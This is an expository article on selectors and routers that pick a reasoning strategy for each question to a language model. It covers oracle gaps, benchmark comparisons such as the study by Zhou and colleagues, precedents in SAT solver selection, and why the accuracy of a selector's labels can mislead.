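# Language models as planners that choose a reasoning strategy for each question: selection methods, routing and the cost of wrong choices

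## Strategies, selectors and the choice made for each question

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers can ask it to answer a question outright, tell it to write out its reasoning first, let it run code or search the web, or have it criticise and redo its own draft. Each of these fixed procedures for using a model is called a strategy. No single strategy is best for every question, and the elaborate ones take more time and money, so researchers have built selectors, which read a question and pick one option from a predefined list called the pool. A selector can be a small trained classifier, a hand-written rule, or a language model whose prompt describes the options. Whether a selector is worth using depends on how much a perfect choice would gain and how much of that gain the selector achieves.

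### The common strategies

Direct answering takes one call (one request to the model) and no tools. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026), who compared six strategies in *Select-then-Solve* using one shared codebase, point out that a capable model may still work through several steps on its own when the prompt prescribes none.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, eight in one experiment. Many later prompts drop the examples and just instruct the model to think step by step. Both versions use one model call and no tools.

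With code execution, the model writes a program and a computer runs it. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The chain of thought subtracts the returned loaves and gets 62 loaves left, but the right answer is 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74. In PAL, the model writes the steps as lines of Python with named variables, and the Python interpreter runs the finished program once. This removes arithmetic errors, but the answer will still be wrong if the program sets up the wrong sum.

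ReAct is a loop for questions that need outside information. The model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result (the observation), and repeats these steps until it is ready to answer. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the model a deliberately simple Wikipedia tool with three actions: fetch the opening of a page, find the next sentence containing a given string, and finish with an answer.

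In plan-then-execute, the model first writes a numbered plan without solving anything, then carries it out with tools. In the version Zhou and colleagues tested, the model doesn't revise the plan along the way.

Reflection starts from a draft. In *Self-Refine* (2023), the model comments on its own answer and rewrites it, guided only by instructions and a few examples. *Reflexion* (2023) uses an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a third model that turns the score into written advice, which is added to the actor's memory for the next trial.

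Tree of Thoughts searches over partial solutions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the method into a generator that proposes next steps, an evaluator that rates them, and a search algorithm that decides which to pursue. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests it on the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes first moves such as 13 − 9 = 4, rates each resulting position three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", keeps the best five, and repeats until it reaches a solution such as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). The method uses no tools, but it generates about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, compared with roughly 67 for a single chain of thought.

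The table gives the number of calls for each strategy. The ranges come from the setup of Zhou and colleagues, who capped ReAct at 15 turns and reflection at three rounds of revision, so the upper ends reflect these caps as much as the methods.

| Strategy | Model calls per question | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answering | 1 | none |
| Chain of thought | 1 | none |
| Code execution | 1 if the program runs once, as in PAL; 2–10 if the model writes it in stages | Python, sometimes web search |
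| ReAct | 1–15 | web search, Python |
| Plan-then-execute | 2–16 | web search, Python |
| Reflection | 3–45 | web search, Python |
| Tree of Thoughts | many; 5 to 100 times the generated tokens of chain of thought | none |

### One question from input to answer

Zhou and colleagues call their pipeline select-then-solve. One test question asks it for the first name of the character in the Polish series *Magda M.* whose actor also played Ray in the Polish version of *Everybody Loves Raymond*.

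An embedding model first turns the question into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. A classifier uses the list to choose one of six strategies, and only that strategy runs. Choosing the strategy takes one cheap embedding request and no call to the language model.

If the classifier picks ReAct, the answer is correct. With GPT-5, the ReAct loop searched in English, switched to Polish, found the remake and its lead actor, looked up that actor's other role, and returned the right name, Wojciech, after seven tool calls and 21,248 tokens. If the classifier had picked direct answering, the reply would have been Andrzej, which is wrong, and would have used 5,192 tokens. Chain of thought also gave a wrong name, Bartek. All three replies are Polish first names, so a reader can't tell from the reply alone which one is correct.

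More elaborate strategies don't always do better, though. Another question describes a dialysis centre and a towel factory that both check their equipment, and asks whether a false alarm or a missed fault is the more serious mistake in each place. GPT-5 answered correctly in 900 tokens when asked directly. It answered incorrectly with each of ReAct, plan-then-execute and reflection, and in the reflection run it judged its wrong answer satisfactory. Zhou and colleagues chose both cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each kind is. Measuring how often strategies differ, and by how much, requires whole benchmarks.

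### The problem in symbols

Write S for the pool and x for a question. Let a(x, s) be the probability that strategy s solves question x. It is a probability because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same strategy can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A selector is a function r that maps each question x to a strategy r(x) in S. Over N questions its accuracy is the average

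A(r) = (1/N) Σ a(x, r(x)),

where the sum runs over the questions. The selector sees only x. It doesn't know a(x, s) and has to estimate, from the text of the question, which strategy has the best chance.

A useful selector's accuracy lies between that of the best fixed option and that of the oracle. The best fixed option is the strategy s in S with the highest average accuracy over all questions, (1/N) Σ a(x, s). The oracle is a hypothetical selector that always chooses the best strategy for each question, so its accuracy is (1/N) Σ maxₛ a(x, s). It is always at least as accurate as the best fixed option, and the two are equal only if one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every question. The oracle gap is the oracle's accuracy minus that of the best fixed option.

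In this invented example, the pool holds direct answering, code execution and a ReAct loop with only a search tool. A 1 means the strategy solves the question, and a 0 means it fails.

| Question | Direct | Code | ReAct | Oracle | Example selector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (picks direct) |
| Product of two nine-digit numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (picks code) |
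| Minor character in a foreign series | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (picks ReAct) |
| Which statistical error is worse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (picks ReAct) |
| Result of last week's election | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (picks ReAct) |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% | 60% | 100% | 80% |

ReAct is the best fixed option at 60% and the oracle reaches 100%, so the oracle gap is 40 percentage points. The example selector gets four of the five questions right, which closes 20 of those 40 points and gives it a recovered share of half. The first question does not add to the gap, because every strategy solves it and the choice affects only the cost. The other four are discordant, meaning that some strategies solve them and others don't, so the choice decides the result. If none of the three strategies solved a question, the oracle would get it wrong too.

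The recovered share depends on the baseline. The same selector recovers 40 of 60 points, or two thirds, when the baseline is direct answering instead of the best fixed option. Published figures use different baselines, sometimes within one paper. For example, Zhou and colleagues define the oracle gap from the best fixed option but compute the recovered share from direct answering.

The definition of the oracle also varies. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) defines it by expected performance, as in the formula above. Experimenters rarely know each strategy's probability of success, so they usually run each strategy once and count a question as solved if any run succeeded. This counts lucky successes, so the resulting oracle score is on average at or above the value in the formula.

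Selectors often have to weigh accuracy against cost. The survey *Doing More with Less* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule in which the selector chooses the option that maximizes score minus λ times cost, within a spending limit per question. The score represents the quality of the answer, and λ sets how much quality the operator will give up to save a unit of cost. With λ at zero and no spending limit, the rule picks the most accurate option.

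### Algorithm selection before language models

This structure is not specific to language models. The computer scientist John Rice posed the general problem of choosing an algorithm for each problem instance in a Purdue University technical report, Rice (1975), *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, and published it in 1976. Practical systems came some decades later. Researchers in that field call the best fixed option the single best solver and the oracle the virtual best solver.

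Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, became the showcase for algorithm selection. A SAT problem is a logical formula over true-or-false variables, and a solver has to find values that make the formula true or establish that none exist. The many good solvers have very different strengths. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) ran seven of them with a limit of 1,200 seconds per formula and kept the formulas that at least one could solve. Of these, the solver Eureka solved 84% of those from industrial applications but only 40% of the randomly generated ones, while Kcnfs06 solved 13% and 81%.

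Their system, SATzilla, works much like the pipeline above. It first runs two solvers for a few seconds each to solve the easy formulas. It then computes up to 48 features of the formula, such as its numbers of variables and clauses and the results of very short trial searches. For each solver in the pool, a regression model predicts the running time from these features, and SATzilla runs the solver with the best prediction. The time spent computing features counts toward SATzilla's own running time. On a mixed collection of formulas, it averaged 159 seconds, against 389 for the best single solver, and solved 20% more formulas within the time limit. Versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. According to *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018), the SAT competition later barred selection systems for some years before giving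 them a special track.

Across combinatorial problems more widely, Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Algorithm Selection*, report that leading selectors closed between 25% and 96% of the gap between the single best solver and the oracle. They expect large gains where the algorithms have complementary strengths and quickly computed features of the instance predict which one will do well.

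For language models, the second condition is the doubtful one. Decades of work on SAT produced features that track how hard a formula is, whereas a selector for a language model usually has little more than the wording of the question. Mistakes are also harder to notice, because a language model with an unsuitable strategy still returns an answer, whereas a poorly suited SAT solver typically runs out of time.

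### What a selector chooses, and when

The options in a pool can be models or whole workflows as well as strategies. A selector that chooses between models, such as a small cheap one and a large expensive one, is a model router, though many papers use "router" for any selector. A workflow is a prepared sequence that may combine several models, a document search and a checking step. The formal problem is the same in all these cases, but results don't automatically transfer, since two models may differ mainly in general ability, while two strategies around one model share its knowledge and its weaknesses. Varangot-Reille and colleagues also separate routing from the mixture-of-experts design, in which a gate inside a single neural network sends each input to some of the network's parts. The network learns the gate together with those parts, while a router sits outside existing systems, and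 its operator can add or remove options later.

Most selectors choose a strategy before the model has written anything, which uses the least computation because only one option runs. A system can also reconsider during the reasoning, for example by moving from prose to code halfway through, but it then has to judge whether further computation is worthwhile. Choosing during the process also has a precedent in SAT research, where Xu and colleagues cite a solver that learned which branching rule to apply at each decision point of its search.

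A system can also check a first answer before deciding whether to try another option. A cascade starts with an option that uses less compute and moves to a stronger one if the check fails, so some questions need two or more attempts. The ReAct paper contains an early rule of this kind for switching between strategies. On HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, Yao and colleagues stopped the ReAct loop if it had no answer after seven steps and instead used the most common answer among 21 sampled chains of thought. They also tried the reverse order, switching to ReAct when the most common answer had less than half the votes. Both combinations slightly outperformed every single prompting method in the comparison on HotpotQA and on a fact-checking benchmark. The better one on HotpotQA reached 35.1%, against 33.4% for voting alone.

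## How much strategies differ on the same questions

Choosing a strategy for each question can raise accuracy only if different strategies solve different questions. Testing this requires changing only the strategy while keeping the model, questions and scoring the same. Papers that introduce a strategy seldom do this, and usually test it on tasks that suit it, with their own prompts and tools. Zhou and colleagues compared six strategies under the same conditions.

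### Six strategies, four models, ten benchmarks

The study tested GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini-3-Flash from Google, and two models from Alibaba, Qwen3-Max and the much smaller Qwen3-30B. Each model answered the same 761 questions with each strategy, and about 18,000 of the 18,264 planned runs finished. Only some of the strategies had tools, so comparing ReAct with direct answering measures the combined effect of ReAct's loop and its tools. In ReCode, the code-execution strategy, the model writes a program with placeholder functions and then fills them in.

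The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-5 solved.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Direct | Chain of thought | ReAct | Plan-then-execute | Reflection | Code execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | writing Python functions | 100 | 85 | 70 | 86 | 35 | 85 | 95 |
| MATH500 | competition mathematics | 100 | 86 | 84 | 80 | 75 | 69 | 86 |
| AIME | olympiad-style mathematics | 60 | 90 | 87 | 87 | 90 | 75 | 88 |
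| HotpotQA | questions that combine several facts | 100 | 62 | 58 | 70 | 69 | 67 | 61 |
| Natural Questions | short factual questions | 100 | 37 | 26 | 27 | 27 | 29 | 35 |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exam questions | 100 | 88 | 89 | 89 | 83 | 85 | 84 |
| HLE | expert-level questions | 50 | 20 | 16 | 26 | 22 | 22 | 20 |
| GAIA | assistant tasks that need the web or files | 50 | 28 | 40 | 72 | 68 | 58 | 38 |
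| SEAL | recent events | 50 | 16 | 34 | 28 | 48 | 46 | 10 |
| τ-bench | customer-service workflows | 51 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean of the ten | | | 51.8 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 52.5 |

The strategies have similar average scores but can differ widely on a single benchmark. On GAIA, ReAct solved 36 of 50 questions and direct answering solved 14, a difference of 44 percentage points. On SEAL, which asks about events too recent to be in the model's training data, plan-then-execute scored 32 points higher than direct answering. On MMLU, where the model mostly either knows the answer or doesn't, all six strategies scored within six points of each other.

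Chain of thought lowered GPT-5's HumanEval score by 15 points. The same prompt raised Qwen3-30B's score from 18% to 64% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 73% to 99%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a prescribed structure makes up for what a weaker model can't do alone but hinders a stronger one. Their results only partly support this. On GAIA, ReAct raised GPT-5's score by 44 points and Qwen3-30B's by only 16. They also say the gap between direct answering and the best strategy on MATH500 shrinks from 23 points for Qwen3-30B to zero for GPT-5, but in their results direct answering is the best strategy for Qwen3-30B too, at 42%.

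The strategies differ in token use even where they tie on accuracy. Compared with direct answering, chain of thought used 1.0 to 1.1 times as many tokens, code execution 2.8 times, ReAct 4.0 times, plan-then-execute 6.9 times and reflection 9.4 times. On HLE, reflection's extra tokens gave GPT-5 one more correct answer out of 50.

### How one model reaches different answers

A question about a dialysis centre and a towel factory helps explain the differences. In its three wrong answers, GPT-5 treated a missed fault as worse than a false alarm in both places. That is right for dialysis, but stopping a towel factory for no reason costs more than letting some badly sized towels through. In these runs, the model's reasoning focused on the harm from defective towels and moved away from the simpler answer.

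The second question asks which country was the second-largest rice producer in 2023 according to the Food and Agriculture Organization. The reference answer is China. GPT-5 answered India when asked directly, with chain of thought, and with code execution. ReAct got the right answer after five tool calls and 11,174 tokens, and plan-then-execute after nine calls and 25,600 tokens. Reflection made ten tool calls, used 32,650 tokens, and still answered India. Its searches had found conflicting evidence, but the self-critique kept the model's initial answer.

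For some questions, the choice of strategy does not affect accuracy. On an HLE problem about braid groups, all six strategies gave the same wrong answer, 362,880, and together used about 295,000 tokens.

### Checking the 17.1-point oracle gap

Zhou and colleagues report that an oracle beats the best fixed option by 17.1 points on average. Their own figures don't support that number:

| Model | Best fixed option | Oracle | Gap as printed | Gap from the two columns |
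| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% (ReAct) | 74.1% | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.1% (chain of thought) | 75.2% | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 46.5% (ReAct) | 72.5% | 21.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.7% (ReAct) | 55.7% | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| Average | 49.0% | 69.4% | 17.1 | 20.4 |

The printed gaps average 19.3 points, but the averages in the bottom row differ by 20.4, probably because the Qwen3-Max row mixes two kinds of average. Its 46.5% for ReAct is the mean of the ten benchmark scores, which gives a benchmark of 50 questions the same weight as one of 100. If every question counts equally, ReAct scores 51.0% (388 of 761 questions), which gives the printed gap of 21.6. The other three models' best fixed options all count every question equally. On that basis, the average gap is about 19 points across all the questions and 18.6 on the 229 that Zhou and colleagues held out to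 test their selectors.

The headline figure is slightly too low arithmetically. There are reasons to think 19 points overstates what choosing a strategy for each question could gain, though that is harder to judge.

Some of the low scores look like failures of the test setup. Gemini-3-Flash solved 82% of MATH500 directly but 12% with ReAct, 15% with reflection and 25% with plan-then-execute. On AIME its score fell from 40% to 3% with ReAct, yet it scored 98% on HumanEval with the same ReAct loop. Access to a Python tool shouldn't make a model this much worse at mathematics, so it's more likely that the scoring code couldn't find the number in the final reply, or that the loop ended without one. Qwen3-Max with reflection scored 10% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Zhou and colleagues mention a "format fix" for code execution on HumanEval but don't explain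 these scores. A few Gemini scores also can't come from a full set of questions. For example, 15.0% of 51 tasks isn't a whole number.

Such failures inflate the oracle gap because they lower a fixed strategy's score, while the oracle picks another strategy for those questions. If ReAct had matched direct answering on the two mathematics benchmarks, Gemini-3-Flash would have solved about 61% of all questions with it, making ReAct the model's best fixed strategy. The gap would then be about 14 points instead of 19, unless the repaired runs also raised the oracle's score.

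Each strategy also ran only once per question, so some of the oracle's successes are luck. However, the oracle in the table picks from five strategies, excluding direct answering. Adding it could widen the gap but not narrow it, because direct answering isn't the best fixed option for any of the four models.

Based on the matrix, GPT-5 would have solved about 67% of the questions with the best strategy for each benchmark, against 61.8% with ReAct throughout and 74.1% with the oracle. So roughly 5 points of the oracle's 12-point lead over ReAct come from differences between kinds of task, which a selector could in principle learn from the type of question. The rest comes from differences among questions in the same benchmark, or from chance. Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap between two strategies by dividing the number of questions both solved by the number at least one solved. The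 most similar pair, chain of thought and reflection, reached only 0.61.

### Which questions benefit from written reasoning

The contrast between mathematics and factual questions was already clear in 2024. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain of thought with direct answering from 110 papers. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it.

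Their own tests on 20 datasets and 14 models gave similar results. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from cases where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign, which is nearly a selection rule in itself. But for questions without mathematics, they found no feature that indicated when chain of thought would help, which is a problem for a selector that sees only the question.

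Sprague and colleagues also studied why chain of thought helps. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a Python program, and compared three ways of finishing: answering straight from the plan, working through it step by step, or passing it to an interpreter or logic solver. On many datasets, having a plan explained little of the gain, and most of it came from carrying out the steps in writing. Using the interpreter or solver did better still in most settings, so code execution is often the stronger option on the problems where chain of thought helps most.

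These findings cast further doubt on some results in the later comparison. Chain of thought lowered MMLU scores by 22 to 30 points for the three models other than GPT-5, whereas Sprague and colleagues found it made almost no difference on MMLU questions without mathematics. Scores would drop like this if the scoring code failed to extract an option letter from longer replies.

Model size also matters. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *StyleBench*, compared five ways of writing out reasoning on 15 open models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These were chain of thought, two compressed styles (Chain-of-Draft and Sketch-of-Thought), and two that explore alternatives (Tree of Thoughts and Algorithm-of-Thought). Averaged over models of similar size, chain of thought did best on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and Sketch-of-Thought did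 best on the logic questions of LogiQA. The exploring styles helped only in models above 15 billion parameters, and mainly on AIME and the Game of 24. In one example with the numbers 2, 3, 13 and 13, only Algorithm-of-Thought produced 13 × 3 − 13 − 2, while the other styles stopped without an answer or ran out of space.

Qwen-7B-Instruct's scores with these styles range from 29.4% to 51.8% on LogiQA, but only from 89.8% to 92.8% on GSM8K. Chain-of-Draft is the best fixed style, averaging 54.0% over the five tasks. Using the best style for each task would raise the average to 55.2%. Guo and colleagues also trained a selector on labelled examples, which averaged 53.3%, below the best fixed style. Another selector, which they trained by reinforcement learning and which could also invent new styles, reached 58.8%.

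Two features of the setup limit these results. First, each style is implemented as a single prompt. The Tree of Thoughts version asks the model to imagine three experts in discussion, instead of running a program that searches over partial solutions. Second, replies on LogiQA, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, were capped at 512 tokens, which may have cut off the wordier styles. Guo and colleagues also report a best average of just above 6% for medium-sized models on CommonsenseQA. That figure is plainly wrong or reflects failed scoring, because guessing among the five options would score about 20% and Qwen-7B-Instruct scored 73% to 81%.

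### Models that reason without being asked

Developers now train many models to reason at length by default, and for these the prompt matters less. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step gave only marginal gains and took 20% to 80% more time. Non-reasoning models improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that such prompts may conflict with how a trained model tends to reason.

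A smaller gap between direct and chain-of-thought prompts doesn't mean that reasoning has stopped helping, because the model may also reason when asked to answer directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, noticed that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. They therefore measured direct answering in two ways. In the first, they asked for only the final answer. In the second, they also wrote the start of the answer for the model and cut off its output after 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

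The most accurate model tested, the commercial Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points on MATH-500 from chain of thought when the baseline prompt only asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points when the baseline forced one. When asked for only the answer, it wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of the questions. Among 29 smaller open models, switching between these two baselines changed which model gained more from chain of thought in about one in five pairs.

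The smaller number is usually the relevant one for a selector, because an operator who picks "direct answering" will normally just ask the model for a direct answer. The smaller number also fits the GPT-5 results of Zhou and colleagues, where chain of thought used hardly more tokens than direct answering and scored half a point lower on average. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. With such models, direct answering and chain of thought may be nearly the same strategy.

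### Strategies with tools on newer models

Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so there is less reason to expect tool-using strategies to converge. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested this by comparing three strategies on 139 GAIA questions, with five models and three attempts per question, and published the hypotheses before collecting the data. The strategies were ReAct, plan-then-execute, and a team design in which a planner splits up the task, an actor works on the parts and a rater reviews the progress.

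On the harder questions, the best and worst strategies for Claude Opus 4.7 were 28 points apart, at 84% and 56%. These figures exclude runs interrupted by a software fault at the provider; counting those runs as wrong halves the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the spread was 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the strategy. Among the three Claude models, this held on the easier questions, where the spread fell from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for the largest. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the spreads were 26, 22 and 28 points from smallest to largest.

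The 28 points overstate the effect of the strategy alone, because ReAct ran with a different web tool and without the text editor that the other two strategies had. Those two had identical tools, but their results still sometimes differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved 86.0% of the harder questions with plan-then-execute and 75.2% with the team design. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the results don't show how much built-in reasoning would narrow the differences between strategies.

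The ranking by cost also changed. ReAct was the most expensive of the three strategies on the harder questions, with 22 tool calls per attempt against 6 for plan-then-execute, whereas Zhou and colleagues found plan-then-execute more expensive than ReAct. A strategy's cost evidently depends a good deal on who implements it, so a selector's operators have to measure it in their own implementation.

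Programming tasks give a second estimate of the oracle gap. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five coding agents that all use GPT-4o but differ in their prompts, tools and steps. Of 300 real software issues, the best agent solved 147, while 184 were solved by at least one agent, an oracle gap of 12 percentage points. Only 52 were solved by all five.

GPT-4o is an old model, and published scores for coding agents suggest that the spread is smaller for newer models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists results from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Different teams produced these numbers under different conditions, and the last range covers two models, so they are evidence of a trend at most.

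*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a controlled test of three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks inside three coding agents. One agent, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The best and worst agents were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. The choice of agent explained 0.3% of the variation in whether runs succeeded, compared with 32% for the task.

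Scores near the ceiling leave little room for strategies to differ, but some differences remain. With GLM-5.3, mini-swe-agent solved 15 tasks that Pi failed, and Pi solved 21 that mini-swe-agent failed. An oracle that chose the better agent for each task would score 98.9%, against 96.6% for Pi alone, though some of those 36 results would probably differ on a second run. The potential savings in tokens are larger. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi, with 96.0% accuracy, and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with 97.5%.

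## How a wrong choice changes final accuracy

A wrong choice of strategy lowers final accuracy only on discordant questions, which some strategies answer correctly and others do not. A selector that makes many wrong choices can therefore lose fewer answers than one that makes few. Its effect on accuracy depends on how many of its errors fall on discordant questions and on how many choices a task requires.

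### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Suppose the selector picks strategy s for question x with probability p(s | x), and s then solves x with probability a(x, s). The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) × a(x, s),

where the sum runs over the strategies in the pool. Better selection raises p for the strategies that work on x, and better execution raises a.

The formula also applies to a model that picks its own approach while reasoning, with no separate selector. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, sorted 16 answers to each question by approach. On one programming question, the Qwen3-14B base model used three approaches. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it used a single approach in all 16 answers. In their analysis, training can raise or lower accuracy by changing which approach the model picks,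 even if the model gets no better at carrying out any of them.

With two strategies, A and B, that each either solve a question or fail, the formula becomes a count:

accuracy = both + (A only) × r_A + (B only) × r_B.

Here "both" is the share of questions that both strategies solve, r_A is the share of A-only questions that the selector sends to A, and r_B is the share of B-only questions that it sends to B.

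In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, strategy A is a ReAct loop that uses 4 units of tokens per question, and strategy B is direct answering, which uses 1 unit. Zhou and colleagues measured about this ratio.

| Group | Questions | Answer with A | Answer with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both solve it | 500 | right | right |
| Only A solves it | 150 | right | wrong |
| Only B solves it | 100 | wrong | right |
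| Neither solves it | 250 | wrong | wrong |

Always using strategy A gives 65% accuracy, always using B gives 60%, and an oracle that picks the right strategy for each question gets 75%. A coin flip gets half of the 250 questions that only one strategy answers correctly, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%, which is worse than always using A.

### The break-even point

Compared with always using A, a selector gains the B-only questions that it sends to B and loses the A-only questions that it sends to B. Whatever it sends to A makes no difference. In the example, the net gain in questions is

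100 × r_B − 150 × (1 − r_A).

If the selector chooses correctly at the same rate r on both groups, the gain is 250r − 150 questions, which is positive only when r is above 60%. At 70% the selector gains 25 questions and reaches 67.5% accuracy, and it needs 80% to recover half of the oracle gap. A selector that switches less often can also gain 25 questions, by moving only 30 of the B-only questions to B and wrongly moving 5 of the A-only ones.

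*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves that the oracle gap equals the share of questions that the best fixed option fails and some other option solves. In the example, these are the 100 B-only questions, or 10 points. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) gives the break-even condition for a pool of any size. Let L be the oracle gap, D the share of questions that are discordant, and e the share of discordant questions on which the selector picks an option that fails. The selector's accuracy is D × e below the oracle's, so it beats the best fixed option exactly when e < L/D. In the example, L/D is 10/25, so the selector beats the best fixed option if it is wrong on fewer than 40% of the discordant questions.

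This threshold rises as one option becomes dominant. If A alone solved 240 questions and B alone solved 10, there would still be 250 discordant questions, but a selector would have to be right on more than 96% of them to beat always using A. If each alone solved 125, the selector would have to be right on more than 50%. Selection therefore improves accuracy most easily when the options have similar average accuracy and solve different questions.

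Cakiroglu and colleagues tested this condition on two vision-language models that they had trained on different mathematics datasets. Their selector sent each problem to the model trained on the dataset the problem came from. They counted a problem as solved if a model's success rate over repeated attempts reached a set threshold. At a 10% threshold, the selector chose wrongly on 49% of the discordant problems, above the break-even error of 42%, and scored 0.9 points lower than the better model alone. At a 70% threshold, it chose wrongly on 18%, below the break-even error of 33%, and scored 1.9 points higher, although the confidence interval reached down to zero. For another pool, of five models tested on Geometry3K, a selector needed to be right on more than 51.8% of the discordant problems.

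Selectors in production can also do worse than a single fixed workflow. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a rule-based selector in a system that answers questions from documents. On 494 test queries, the selector scored 4.202 on the main quality measure, slightly below the 4.258 the system scored when it used one workflow, HyDE, for every query. In HyDE, the model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches for documents that resemble it.

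When strategies succeed only some of the time, a wrong choice lowers expected accuracy by the difference between the success rates of the better strategy and the chosen one. If the better strategy succeeds 80% of the time, choosing one that succeeds 70% of the time loses an average of one correct answer in every ten questions, and choosing one that never succeeds loses eight.

### Why label accuracy misleads

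Researchers usually train a selector by labeling each question with the cheapest option that solved it, then report how often the selector's choice matches the label. This label accuracy counts all errors equally. In the example, B is cheaper, so the 500 questions that both strategies solve are labeled B. Suppose the 250 that neither solves are also labeled B.

| Selector | Label accuracy | Final accuracy | Cost per question |
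| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 15% | 65% | 4.00 |
| Always B | 85% | 60% | 1.00 |
| 100 label errors, all on discordant questions | 90% | 65% | 1.39 |
| 100 label errors, made up of 10% of each group | 90% | 72.5% | 1.66 |
| 100 label errors, all on questions that both solve | 90% | 75% | 1.75 |
| Oracle | 100% | 75% | 1.45 |

Three selectors with 90% label accuracy have final accuracies ranging from 65%, no better than always using A, to 75%, which equals the oracle. The 65% row assumes that 60 of the errors fall on A-only questions and 40 on B-only questions. A different split could change the cost but not the accuracy, because every wrong choice on a question that only one strategy answers correctly loses exactly one answer.

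Always choosing B gets 85% of the labels right, and trained selectors can end up doing the same. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained three classifiers to choose among four Gemma 4 models of increasing size. The smallest model was the correct label for 79.3% of the questions. All three classifiers reached between 79.27% and 79.40% label accuracy, and they almost never correctly chose a larger model. A classifier trained on random numbers instead of question features scored the same. Weighting the rarer labels more heavily lowered label accuracy to 41.6%, but the classifier then recognised some of the questions that needed each larger model.

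Garg and Sagtani report that the classifier reached 78.7% final accuracy on their instruction-following test, 7.9 points below the oracle's 86.6%. That is hard to reconcile with their other results, because the classifier almost always chose the smallest model, which answered 66.4% of the questions in that dataset correctly. The 78.7% is probably label accuracy, meaning how often the classifier predicted the correct label. If so, the real loss is about 20 points. On medical exam questions, which weren't in the training data, the classifier got 39.2%, while the largest model could answer about 83%. It sent 621 questions to too small a model and one to too large a model.

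Low label accuracy can also be harmless. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a small classifier to predict how hard a question is. The prediction determines how many candidate sets of worked examples the system may screen before it puts one in the prompt. On a five-way sentiment task, the classifier predicted the right difficulty level only 53.8% of the time with one model and 48.5% with another. They argue that many of these errors are mild, because neighbouring levels lead to similar treatment and a question rated too hard only gets more screening. The damaging errors are systematic ones that rate hard questions as easy.

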